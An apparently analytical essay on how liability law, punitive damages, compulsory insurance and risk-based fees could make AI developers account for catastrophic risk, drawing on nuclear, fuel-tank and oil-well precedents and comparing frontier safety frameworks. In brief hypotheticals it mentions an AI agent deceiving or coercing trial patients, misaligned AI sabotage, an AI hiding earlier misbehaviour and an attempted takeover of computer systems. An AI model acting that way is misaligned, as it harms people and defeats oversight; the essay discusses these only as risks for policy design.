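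Much also depends on what a precaution does. One that makes a disaster less likely saves even a poor developer something. But an emergency shutdown that cut the damage from $1 trillion to $500 billion would save a developer with $50 billion nothing at all, since either accident would bankrupt it. (*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* discusses the opposite error, in which such companies are too careful, but finds that it never occurs with precautions that only limit the damage.)

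### What a leading developer could pay

*Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that Anthropic had more cash at the end of June 2026 than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the amount at $131 billion. In November, the company raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Together, these amounts come to roughly $210 billion, before subtracting whatever the company has spent since.

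Anthropic has enough cash to pay for a $20 billion accident ten times over, but a $1 trillion accident would cost nearly five times its cash. Victims might also claim a share of the business, which had a stock market value of $1.5 trillion at its debut (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*). But investors would pay far less for an AI company whose model had just done $1 trillion of damage. Suppliers could have claims too. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power.

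Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation matters more for deterrence than its cash, because the shareholders could lose all of it. A company worth that much has strong financial reasons to avoid a $1 trillion accident, even if it could not pay the victims in full. A developer worth $5 billion would have very little financial reason to avoid the same accident, because its shareholders could lose at most $5 billion. Some losses would far exceed even Anthropic's value. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that someone could use AI to release a more destructive virus.

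Nobody could sue after human extinction, but its expected cost can still be calculated. American regulators value a life at about $10 million when they weigh safety rules. At that rate, the lives of eight billion people are worth $80 quadrillion, so even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $80 billion.

### Charging for a disaster before it happens

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for such risks before a catastrophe happens, since there may be no court to collect the money afterward. Courts would award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the victim's loss, after smaller accidents that could have gone much worse.

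Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it can't find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. A court could handle harm on this scale, but the developer could not have ruled out greater harm from a system that would do this.

Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1% chance of a $10 million accident and a 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion one. The larger accident has an expected cost of $100 million. A developer with $50 billion would lose everything in it, but at odds of one in 10,000 that is an expected cost of only $5 million. To charge the developer the full $100 million through an accident that happens 1% of the time, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages to each $10 million accident. (If victims of the larger accident could still collect the developer's $50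 billion, $9.5 billion would be enough.)

Weil sets out the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ/*C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ/*E*ₐ)

*S* is the punitive award, and *N* is the expected harm for which nobody could ever collect, here $100 million. *C*ₚ is the victim's ordinary compensation of $10 million. *C*ₜ is all the ordinary compensation the developer should have expected to owe, which is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. Dividing *C*ₚ by *C*ₜ gives 100, and multiplying that by *N* gives a punitive award of $10 billion.

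The last fraction adjusts for how closely the accident is related to the disaster. *E*ₚ is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of this accident also halve the risk of disaster, and 0.2 if they cut the risk of disaster by only a tenth. *E*ₐ is the average of these values over all the smaller accidents. Suppose there were two kinds of $10 million accident, each with a 0.5% chance of happening. In one, an AI agent deceives patients, and *E*ₚ is 1. In the other, it misreads a dosage table, and *E*ₚ is 0.2. The award would be about $16.7 billion for the deception and $3.3 billion for the misreading.

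In the simpler example, $20 million of safety research might halve the risk of the $1 trillion accident without affecting the smaller one. Under ordinary liability, the research saves the developer only $2.5 million, so it isn't worth the money. With punitive damages, the research also cuts each punitive award to $5 billion, which saves the developer about another $50 million. If the developer instead halved only the risk of the smaller accident, the formula would double each punitive award, and the expected punitive bill would stay at $100 million.

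That safeguard depends on how courts measure *C*ₜ. Weil suggests they could add up the harm the system has actually done. After a single $10 million accident, this shortcut would produce an award of $100 million instead of $10 billion, and the developer's expected punitive damages would be only $1 million. The shortcut works only for systems that are almost certain to cause some smaller accidents.

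### Would courts award $10 billion for a $10 million accident?

Trout (2024) doubts in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that such awards would be constitutional. In 2003, the US Supreme Court overturned a punitive award of $145 million, 145 times the compensation, because it violated the right to due process (Zalma on Insurance). The award in the example is 1,000 times the compensation. American courts also reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and a developer that ran every known test may have shown neither.

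Weil concedes much of this in the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024). Courts have not adopted even Shavell's older proposal to raise damages when injurers often escape liability. Weil has more hope for legislation. A state could pass a statute that drops the requirement of malice or recklessness. The statute would warn developers of what they might owe, which could answer the constitutional concern about fair notice. It is much less clear whether the statute would also justify a ratio of 1,000 to 1.

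A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. Trout expects these estimates to be improvised and to vary widely. Weil replies that juries already put figures on pain and suffering, and that rough estimates are good enough if they are right on average. Experts could help by testing whether the model could have caused a given disaster and how likely it was to do so. The jury would have to judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before release, without treating the accident as proof that the risk was high. Weil adds that a regulator needs to know even more, since it must judge how large the risk is and what developers should do about it.

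Even if jury awards are correct on average, a developer will pay too little on average when some awards exceed what it owns. Suppose the correct award is $40 billion, and juries award $10 billion half the time and $70 billion the other half. A developer with $50 billion could not pay the larger award in full, so it would pay only $30 billion on average.

Trout also thinks developers may find good lawyers a safer investment than safety work. In the example, lawyers who persuaded juries to halve their estimate of the risk would reduce punitive damages as much as research that halved the actual risk. To address this, Weil would also require liability insurance, so that a developer must convince a cautious insurer before releasing a model. The required coverage would grow with the model's dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College (2026) announcement of a talk by Weil, which lists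 the requirement alongside strict liability and punitive damages. Weil prefers strict liability because a victim suing for negligence must name a precaution the developer should have taken, which is hard when nobody knows how to make a system safe.

The most serious difficulty is that a disaster may come without a smaller accident first. An AI system capable of causing a catastrophe might also be able to hide its earlier misbehaviour. Weil replies that the scheme can work with few smaller accidents, or even none, as long as developers expect that one would probably precede a disaster. A failed attempt to take over computer systems, for example, might injure people who could sue. But he accepts that some dangers may come without such warning and would need other policies.

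The smaller accident cannot be too rare either. If its chance were 0.1% instead of 1%, each award would have to be $100 billion, twice what the developer in the example owns. With $50 billion, the developer can pay the full award only if the smaller accident has a chance of at least 0.2%, 20 times that of the disaster. Below that, the judgment-proof problem returns. Compulsory insurance could increase the amount available to pay awards, but Weil puts the largest policies now available at around $10 billion.

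Developers might also prevent the smaller accidents without making a disaster less likely. Weil acknowledges this in an online discussion and says it is why the formula should give so much weight to how closely the two risks are related. Chen's model of liability for AI products gives a reason to doubt that this will be enough. In that model, making developers pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can make society better off, but when developers can aim research specifically at extreme risks, no liability rule is fully efficient and direct regulation can do better.

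### The nuclear alternative

Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes rules modeled on how the United States insures nuclear power. They would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable for these events, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Its liability would also be exclusive, so victims could not sue anyone else. This would simplify lawsuits and limit insurers' total payout for one event, but it would also protect a customer from liability even if that customer had switched off the model's safety features.

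Trout argues that bankruptcy already caps what developers pay, so a legal cap well above what they own, with matching insurance, would give them more reason to be careful by making them responsible for more of the damage. Without a cap, premiums might be too high for anyone to develop AI. Trout thinks a cap far above $200 billion would probably reduce AI development without making developers more careful.

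Developers have grown since Trout wrote this in 2024. A $200 billion cap would now be slightly below Anthropic's cash and far below its market value, so it could reduce what the company stands to lose. Less development may not be a drawback either. Shavell's electricity company should not build its plant if the expected damage exceeds the benefit, but a cap could make building it look worthwhile.

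### How Price-Anderson divides a nuclear accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to attract private investment in nuclear power, and has extended it to 2065. After a severe release of radiation, reactor owners must give up most of their legal defences. The money then comes in layers, which the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes:

| Part of the damage | Who pays |
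|---|---|
| First $500 million | The site's private insurance |
| Next $15 billion | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor |
| Next $0.75 billion | The same owners, through a 5% surcharge |
| Everything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress provides the money |

The owners pay their share after the accident, up to $24.7 million per reactor a year, so victims could wait more than six years for all of it. No American accident has yet used up the first layer. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. In 2025, the first layer cost the owner of a single-reactor site about $1.1 million on average, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

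A worse accident could cost the public tens of billions of dollars. The three-reactor Fukushima disaster in Japan has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, because each reactor would count as a separate incident in the second layer. Victims would have to ask Congress for the other $42 billion or more, and the act does not specify where Congress should get the money.

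Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy because it spares the industry the cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that the act guarantees victims a source of money and has cost taxpayers little so far. Which side is right depends partly on how much the reactor's owner is worth. If a company worth $5 billion caused a $15 billion accident, victims would get far more under the act than they could have collected from the company and its insurer. But if a company worth $40 billion caused a $30 billion accident, the act would cut what victims could collect by nearly half, and other reactor owners would pay most of what remained. An AI developer as rich as Anthropic looks more like the second company.

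The act also does little to reward owners for taking care. In a $10 billion accident, each reactor's owner would pay $100 million of the second layer, whether or not that reactor had failed. The owner of the failed reactor would still lose the plant, which is a powerful reason for caution, but its competitors would pay for most of the public's damage.

### Should rivals pay the rest?

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a version that charges the responsible developer first. If that developer could not pay for a catastrophe, all the other leading developers would have to cover the remainder, with riskier ones paying more. Friedman takes the idea from the American funds through which insurance companies pay a failed insurer's claims. Under the proposal, developers would share some of the harm that would otherwise fall on people outside the industry.

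Suppose five developers each own $50 billion and each have a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion accident. The table compares the proposals, assuming that Weil's punitive damages work as intended and that an insurer covers Trout's full $200 billion for a premium equal to its expected payout.

| Arrangement | Victims collect from the responsible developer or its insurer | Victims collect from rivals | Unpaid | Expected cost to each developer |
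|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $50 billion | 0 | $950 billion | $5 million |
| Weil's punitive damages | $50 billion | 0 | $950 billion | $100 million |
| Trout's cap of $200 billion | $200 billion | 0 | $800 billion | $20 million |
| Friedman's shared liability | $50 billion | $200 billion | $750 billion | $25 million |

Weil's scheme is the only one that makes developers face the whole expected loss, but it gives the victims of the $1 trillion accident nothing extra, because the punitive damages go to people hurt in smaller accidents. Insurers may not offer the $200 billion policy. They have been seeking to exclude AI damage from corporate policies, and state regulators had approved more than 80% of their requests by April 2026, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

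Under Friedman's scheme, a developer's own accident still costs it $50 billion, so its incentive to be careful doesn't change. The extra $20 million of expected cost comes entirely from accidents that its four rivals might cause. The scheme therefore makes AI safer only if developers reduce one another's risks.

Developers might share safety tools, because a tool that halved everyone's risk would save its inventor $12.5 million if it gave the tool away, compared with $2.5 million under ordinary liability. If a $12 million inspection would remove one developer's risk, its four rivals would save $5 million each, so they would gain by funding it together, but none would gain by funding it alone. Friedman expects developers to solve this problem through joint safety agreements or by insuring one another, as many large American law firms do, and suggests exempting such agreements from antitrust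 law.

Developers might be less careful if rivals had to start paying before the responsible developer ran out of money. Suppose rivals paid all damages above $20 billion. A developer that caused a $100 billion accident would then lose $20 billion instead of its entire $50 billion. Friedman would normally make rivals pay only after the developer had nothing left, but might make an exception for a developer on the verge of a safety breakthrough. The rivals' payments could then be loans that the developer had to repay. Even so, a developer that expected to qualify for the exception would have less to fear from an accident.

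Charging riskier developers more would not necessarily reward care. Friedman suggests estimating risk from a developer's computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. A company could double its testing without changing any of these. Trout makes the same criticism of the fees that the government once charged nuclear reactor owners for similar cover. Those fees depended on a plant's maximum power output, so running the plant more safely did not lower them.

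The race models suggest that making developers share the cost of a failure could even discourage care. In Han and colleagues' model of a long race, careful behavior spread less easily when a careful developer also lost its income after a rival's setback. Those developers could do nothing about a rival's carelessness except copy it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, developers can hold one another to a safe pace if they see what the others are doing.

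Nuclear power offers some evidence that companies can police one another. American reactor owners formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice, and their mutual insurer requires them to join. Trout describes a case in which a company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute went to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. The owners policed one another even though they had never paid for another company's accident under Price-Anderson. Trout credits peer pressure, the threat of regulation and the knowledge that one accident could destroy public trust in all of them.

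AI developers share the last of these worries, but they compete for the same customers using secret methods, which an inspector from a rival company would learn. An independent evaluator working inside each company could report dangerous practices to the others without revealing how the company's models work.

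## Does insurance make developers more careful?

Insurance may make an AI developer more careful or less. An insurer has a reason to inspect developers thoroughly, because it pays for the harm caused by dangers it misses. But because the insurer covers the loss, the developer has less reason to prevent it, a problem economists call moral hazard.

Take the developer that owns $100 million and could cause a $400 million accident. A $3 million test would cut the expected loss from $8 million to $2 million. Whether the developer runs the test depends on the insurance:

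| Insurance | What the test saves the developer | Runs the test? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5 million | No |
| Whole loss, same premium with or without the test | 0 | No |
| Whole loss, premium reflects expected claims | $6 million | Yes |
| Only losses above $100 million, same premium either way | $1.5 million | No |

If the premium reflects the risk, the developer has a reason to prevent even damage it could not pay for. The test is worth running if the insurer gives credit for it more than half the time, because the premium then falls by more than $3 million on average.

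The policy in the last row creates no moral hazard, because it pays only for losses that the developer could not have paid itself.

As Shavell pointed out, a company that can't pay for the damage it might cause has little reason to buy full cover. Insurance can therefore make such a developer more careful only if the law requires the developer to buy it.

### Leaking tanks and abandoned wells

In the late 1980s, American regulators required owners of underground fuel tanks to have at least $1 million of coverage for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to provide it, at prices that did not depend on how likely a station's tanks were to leak. By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois rescued its fund by raising its fuel tax. Michigan closed its fund, so station owners had to use private insurers, which charged less for safer equipment.

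Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared 14 years of records from individual sites in Michigan and neighbouring states. After Michigan switched from a state fund to private insurance, the share of its tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to neighbouring states that kept their funds. They estimate that Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. Insurers' prices had given owners a reason to close or replace old tanks before they leaked.

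Careful owners had not simply chosen private insurance while careless ones stayed with the state, because subsidies gave every owner a reason to use state cover where it existed. Owners also had a strong reason to report leaks, since failing to do so could cost $11,000 a day. But because the study compares two kinds of cover, it provides good evidence that risk-based premiums work better than flat ones and little evidence of how careful the same owners would have been with no insurance.

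Texas offers something closer to that comparison. A 2001 law required oil and gas producers to arrange outside cover, usually called a bond, for environmental costs they might not be able to pay. The price depended on a company's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Texas phased in the requirement over a year, as each company's licence came up for renewal. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that the requirement substantially improved small companies' environmental performance and reduced their output. Boomhower's online appendix gives the sizes:

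| Outcome in Texas | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| Wells left unplugged by companies leaving the industry, per lease | Down 65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules, per lease | Down 25% |
| Blowouts, per active drilling rig | Down 69%, or 51% relative to Louisiana |
| Oil and gas output of the smallest 80% of companies | Down about 5% |
| Companies leaving the industry during the phase-in year | Up by 5 to 7 percentage points |

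During the phase-in year, 28% of the smallest fifth of companies left, up from 17% the year before. The rate for the largest fifth stayed at 7%. Some of the improvement therefore came from bad operators leaving rather than from companies taking more care. Their departure still protects people living near the wells, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records.

Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to companies, so the blowout figures cover the whole state and are weaker evidence about the bonded companies than the figures on unplugged wells. A bond differs from ordinary insurance in that the issuer can usually recover what it pays from the company that caused the damage, so the company still has its own money at stake. Texas producers gained an outside party with a reason to check on them and kept most of their own reason to be careful.

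Companies can also shed a liability by selling the asset that creates it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that American companies often transfer low-revenue wells, and that these are especially likely to go to companies with lower revenue. The wells produce similar amounts after the transfer, but the new owners are less likely to plug them. Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. An AI developer could similarly try to shed liability by moving a risky model into a subsidiary with little money, so an insurance requirement would have to apply to whichever company holds the model.

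### When insurers reduce harm

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout argues that insurers can reduce harm only if companies are already too careless, perhaps because they lack assets, face competition, are overconfident or expect a government rescue. Insurers can help most with rare, large accidents that harm outsiders, because customers already put pressure on a company whose product fails them, and frequent small accidents soon show companies what they are doing wrong. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents, but the company did not fund this research.

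Insurers also need a reason to prevent harm rather than just lawsuits. Cyber insurers have paid for lawyers who keep damaging findings about a breach from coming out. Insurers that cover discrimination claims have coached employers on how to avoid being sued. Trout therefore favours clear, strict liability, which leaves less to gain from legal manoeuvres.

The size of the policy matters too, because inspections cost money. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give far more attention to policies above about $100 million. A study of pollution insurance in China found signs that companies became less careful about routine pollution once they were insured. But studies of catastrophic pollution, including the one on fuel tanks, found improvements.

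Insurers also hesitate to pay for safety work that benefits their competitors. If one insurer spends money making a client safer, another can win that client with a lower premium. A single insurer for the whole industry, or a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders), keeps more of the benefit. But under a negligence rule, a single insurer might prefer low safety standards, because courts often judge carelessness against industry practice, and a better practice at one company could make all the others look negligent.

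Evidence from car insurance suggests that insurance can improve safety but can also make people less careful. American insurers funded crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags. In one recent study, drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. But Trout also cites a study that found strong evidence of moral hazard when more drivers bought insurance.

Trout's main example of a specialist insurer is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and uses the results to set premiums. Yet it already insured nuclear operators at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Trout credits much of the later improvement to an inspection institute and a mutual insurer that came after the accident.

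Insurers also have to think of a danger before they can price it. Life insurers had allowed for pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, but insurers covering lost business income had not expected long lockdowns. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, affordable terrorism cover became scarce until the government intervened. Trout doubts that any other institution would have done better, since governments and markets did not foresee these events either.

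### Would it work for AI developers?

Trout sees a case for making developers insure against catastrophes, but little reason to make them insure against ordinary product faults. A chatbot that invents facts loses customers, so its developer already has a reason to fix it.

Trout had expected developers' lack of money to be the main problem there, but concluded that it was not. Commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, and Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that themselves. In 2025, Trout thought a bill that size might bankrupt Anthropic or OpenAI, but Anthropic now has far more cash than that.

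Trout thinks the larger problems are the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and the fact that one developer pays for safety research that helps all of them. An accident at one company could also ruin the whole industry's reputation. Trout concedes that accurate premiums alone would not correct the effects of a race, because each developer would face the same trade-off between safety and speed as before. The improvement would have to come from the insurer's rules, inspections and safety research, which could set a minimum standard for all developers.

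A badly designed insurance requirement would achieve almost nothing. Suppose the law made many AI companies carry about $100 million of cover but let insurers exclude catastrophes. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurance companies they own, so no outsider would check their work. Trout instead proposes a requirement that applies only to the leading developers and only to named catastrophes, sets a minimum of $2 billion of cover, and bans captives.

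Insurers would probably not voluntarily sell policies much above $500 million. Trout would encourage the developers to form a mutual, with the threat that the government would otherwise make insurers create a joint pool. For policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, insurers suggested premiums of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber policies. At 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year.

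If safety work halved the premium, the developer would save $100 million a year. That may be enough to pay for better testing, but not to slow a race. In Gan's race model, waiting a month costs a developer 2.75% of its expected stake, or about $41 billion for a company with $1.5 trillion at stake. A year's saving would pay for less than two hours of delay.

The insurer would therefore need the power to stop a release by refusing cover. In a mutual, that decision would belong partly to the developer's competitors. They would have good reason to stop a dangerous release, since they would help pay for an accident, but they would also gain from blocking a safe one. They might also agree on lenient rules for everyone. An independent board could reduce both problems, but it would lack some of the close knowledge that makes mutuals effective.

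### When one fault hits everyone

Insurance normally works because most policyholders don't suffer a loss in the same year. Correlated losses, which tend to happen together, are much harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies that use AI tools, and each has a 1% chance a year of a fault that costs it $1 million. The insurer has $20 million, including premiums, to pay claims.

| | Each company's fault is independent | One shared fault hits all 1,000 |
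|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance that claims exceed $20 million | About 0.15% | 1% |
| Claims in a bad year | Usually a little over $20 million | $1 billion |

The average loss is the same in both cases, but in the second the insurer pays nothing in most years and then owes 50 times what it has. It would need nearly $1 billion to promise full payment. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, each company's premium would rise by almost $50,000, even though its average loss is $10,000.

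A large insurer could still accept this risk, since it also insures against fires and storms that would rarely strike in the same year. But if the shared fault cost each company $100 million, the total would be $100 billion, nearly a tenth of the capital behind all American property and liability insurance. Adding customers would not spread the risk if they all relied on the same model.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon made the same distinction to the Financial Times in November 2025. He said insurers could handle a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

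### What insurers cover in 2026

Many ordinary business insurance policies do not mention AI. When Trout wrote in late 2025, brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as false chatbot answers and copyright claims. Courts also tend to read unclear policies in the customer's favour. But standard policies exclude many causes of catastrophe, including war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

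Insurers have begun to clarify whether their policies cover AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An insurer can choose a broad version that excludes injury and property damage, or a narrower one that excludes harms such as defamation. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. WR Berkley's wording would exclude almost any use of AI, including products that merely contain it.

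An insurer that has permission to use an exclusion may not have used it. AIG told the newspaper that it had no plans at that point to apply its exclusions. The high approval rate that CSIS reported in April 2026 therefore overstates how much cover businesses had lost.

Other insurers sell policies for AI failures, including start-ups such as Armilla AI and Testudo and established companies such as Munich Re and Chubb. Trout found that these policies covered only small and medium-sized product accidents. They may make customers safer by rewarding them for using tested tools, but they don't cover catastrophes.

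The leading developers' own insurance also looks small. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 1.5% of a $20 billion accident. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had considered setting money aside to insure itself, and that Anthropic was using its own funds towards a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

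When an insurer excludes an AI loss, the business using the AI usually bears it first. Suppose a small company's AI agent causes $10 million of damage to the company's clients. The company has $3 million in assets and pays its AI developer $500,000 a year, which is the most it can recover from the developer under the developer's standard terms. The clients can collect at most $3.5 million in total, unless they can make the developer pay them directly.

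An exclusion can also make companies more careful, because a business that can afford the whole loss now has to pay for it, which removes the moral hazard. If the business can't afford the loss, it has much less reason to change, and its victims bear whatever it can't pay.

### A government insurer that charges in advance

In practice, governments already insure against the largest disasters, because they can't credibly promise to leave victims without help or let an essential industry collapse. They usually charge nothing for this protection, which gives companies another reason to be careless. Trout earlier proposed making AI developers pay for it through a compulsory "AI Disaster Insurance Program".

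Developers of models above a certain size would pay the government a fee for each training run. If a model had a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion accident and private insurers covered the first $20 billion, the fee would be $98 million, or 0.01% of the remaining $980 billion. The developer would pay it whether or not anything went wrong. Weil's punitive damages are meant to impose a similar expected cost, but a court can award them only if a smaller accident happens first.

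The hard part is estimating the chance of a disaster. A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, then survey experts every year about how likely it was. Each expert would also predict how the others would answer. The agency would pay more for answers that turned out to be more common than the experts had predicted. For example, an answer would score well if 30% of experts chose it but they had expected only 15% to do so. An expert who expects most others to answer honestly earns the most, on average, by answering honestly too.

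Developers would contribute estimates because they know things that outsiders don't, but each would want to give a low estimate to reduce its own fee. One solution is to calculate each developer's fee without using its own answers. A falsely low estimate would then reduce only its competitors' fees. Trout would also fine developers that coordinated their answers.

The survey rewards experts for agreeing more than expected, and nobody can check their answers against a disaster that hasn't happened. If most of them share the same mistake, the fee will reflect it. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

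It is also unclear how much the fee would reward an individual developer for safety work. Trout suggests basing it on the computing used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. In the sample survey question, experts estimate how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of computing. If one developer made its model much safer, experts might lower their estimate for every model trained with that much computing, and its rivals' fees would fall as much as its own. Trout criticised the old fees for nuclear plants because they depended on a reactor's power rather than on how safely its owner ran it. The AI fee would need a separate estimate for each developer to avoid the same fault.

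To encourage research that helps everyone, Trout would spend the fees on projects that several developers support. Each project would receive the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. A project would get $4 million if one developer gave $4 million, but $16 million if four developers gave $1 million each, with the government adding the other $12 million. This money would not be available to victims, so taxpayers would still have to pay for most of a disaster.

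### Charging for the risk of extinction

The threat of having to pay compensation couldn't deter a developer from risking human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. As Trout notes, neither governments nor companies can pay for such a disaster.

A fee collected before training could still deter developers from taking risks, because they would pay it while the company, the government and the banks all still existed. The government would not need enough money to cover the loss, because the fee would work as a tax that makes the developer take the risk into account.

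If a developer had to pay a fee equal to the expected cost of the extinction risk it creates, the fee for a one-in-a-million chance would be $80 billion. Halving the risk would save the developer $40 billion, provided it could convince the people setting the fee that the risk had fallen. The richest developers could pay the $8 billion fee for a one-in-ten-million chance, but the fee for a one-in-100,000 chance would be $800 billion, almost four times Anthropic's cash, and would amount to a ban on training the model.

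## Whose losses do developers count in their own risk assessments?

Charging a developer for the risk of a disaster requires an estimate of that risk. The leading developers already publish their own assessments. Their safety frameworks set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous, and their risk reports evaluate how dangerous the current models are. These documents mainly cover harm to the public, most of which the developer would never have to pay for. They leave out most of the smaller losses that contracts and courts deal with.

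### Which harms are large enough to count

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers only "catastrophic risk", meaning the most severe harms that advanced AI might cause, such as threats to human existence. It took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. The company wants the benefits of its models to exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". That standard includes losses to outsiders as well as customers, but only in a catastrophe. PocketOS's deleted database would not count; Anthropic leaves such harms to its other policies.

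The policy names four dangers:

- AI that helps people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.
- AI that can replace the few experts able to design new weapons of this kind. A footnote sets the scale of harm at COVID-19 or worse.
- Misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, with enough access to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
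- AI that automates research, including research on AI itself.

Anthropic crosses its threshold for automated AI research if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress is at least twice as fast as before and automation is a plausible reason.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares Anthropic's thresholds with those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but its thresholds for action describe what a model can do. DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", without a figure. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. It named the danger in its 2025 policy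 but put off setting a threshold, and it dropped the category in the February 2026 version.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose losses count | Everyone's, in a catastrophe | Everyone's, if the harm is severe | Society's, if the harm is severe |
| Unit | Mostly words and capabilities | Deaths, injuries and dollars for severe harm, capabilities for thresholds | Capabilities and added expected harm |
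| Example of a threshold | AI progress at twice its earlier rate | Automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Enough help with cyberattacks to add severe harm |
| What follows | Outside review of any heavily redacted risk report | Safeguards before release | A review of the case for safety before release |
| Role of rivals' models | Can help justify going ahead, but Anthropic also reports absolute risk | Can justify weaker safeguards, under conditions | The cyber threshold compares risk with a world without generative AI |

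A model could cross OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks without crossing DeepMind's. If it can break into well-defended networks by itself, it meets OpenAI's description whether or not anyone is likely to use it that way. DeepMind's wording also requires someone to judge how much harm would follow.

How much risk a developer attributes to its model depends on what it compares the model with. DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons uses the tools available in 2021 as a baseline, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline in the past keeps the threshold from moving as rivals improve. If each company compared its latest model only with the best one already on sale, the industry could become far more dangerous through a series of releases that each looked harmless.

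### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Rivals matter more when a company decides what to do about a danger it has found. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate measures in place in time.

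Version 3.0, released in February 2026, separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. It says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

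OpenAI's framework has a more specific clause, which allows it to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, conclude that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but a very careless rival would leave it a lot of room to weaken its safeguards. Anterola and colleagues quote DeepMind as writing that its measures will protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

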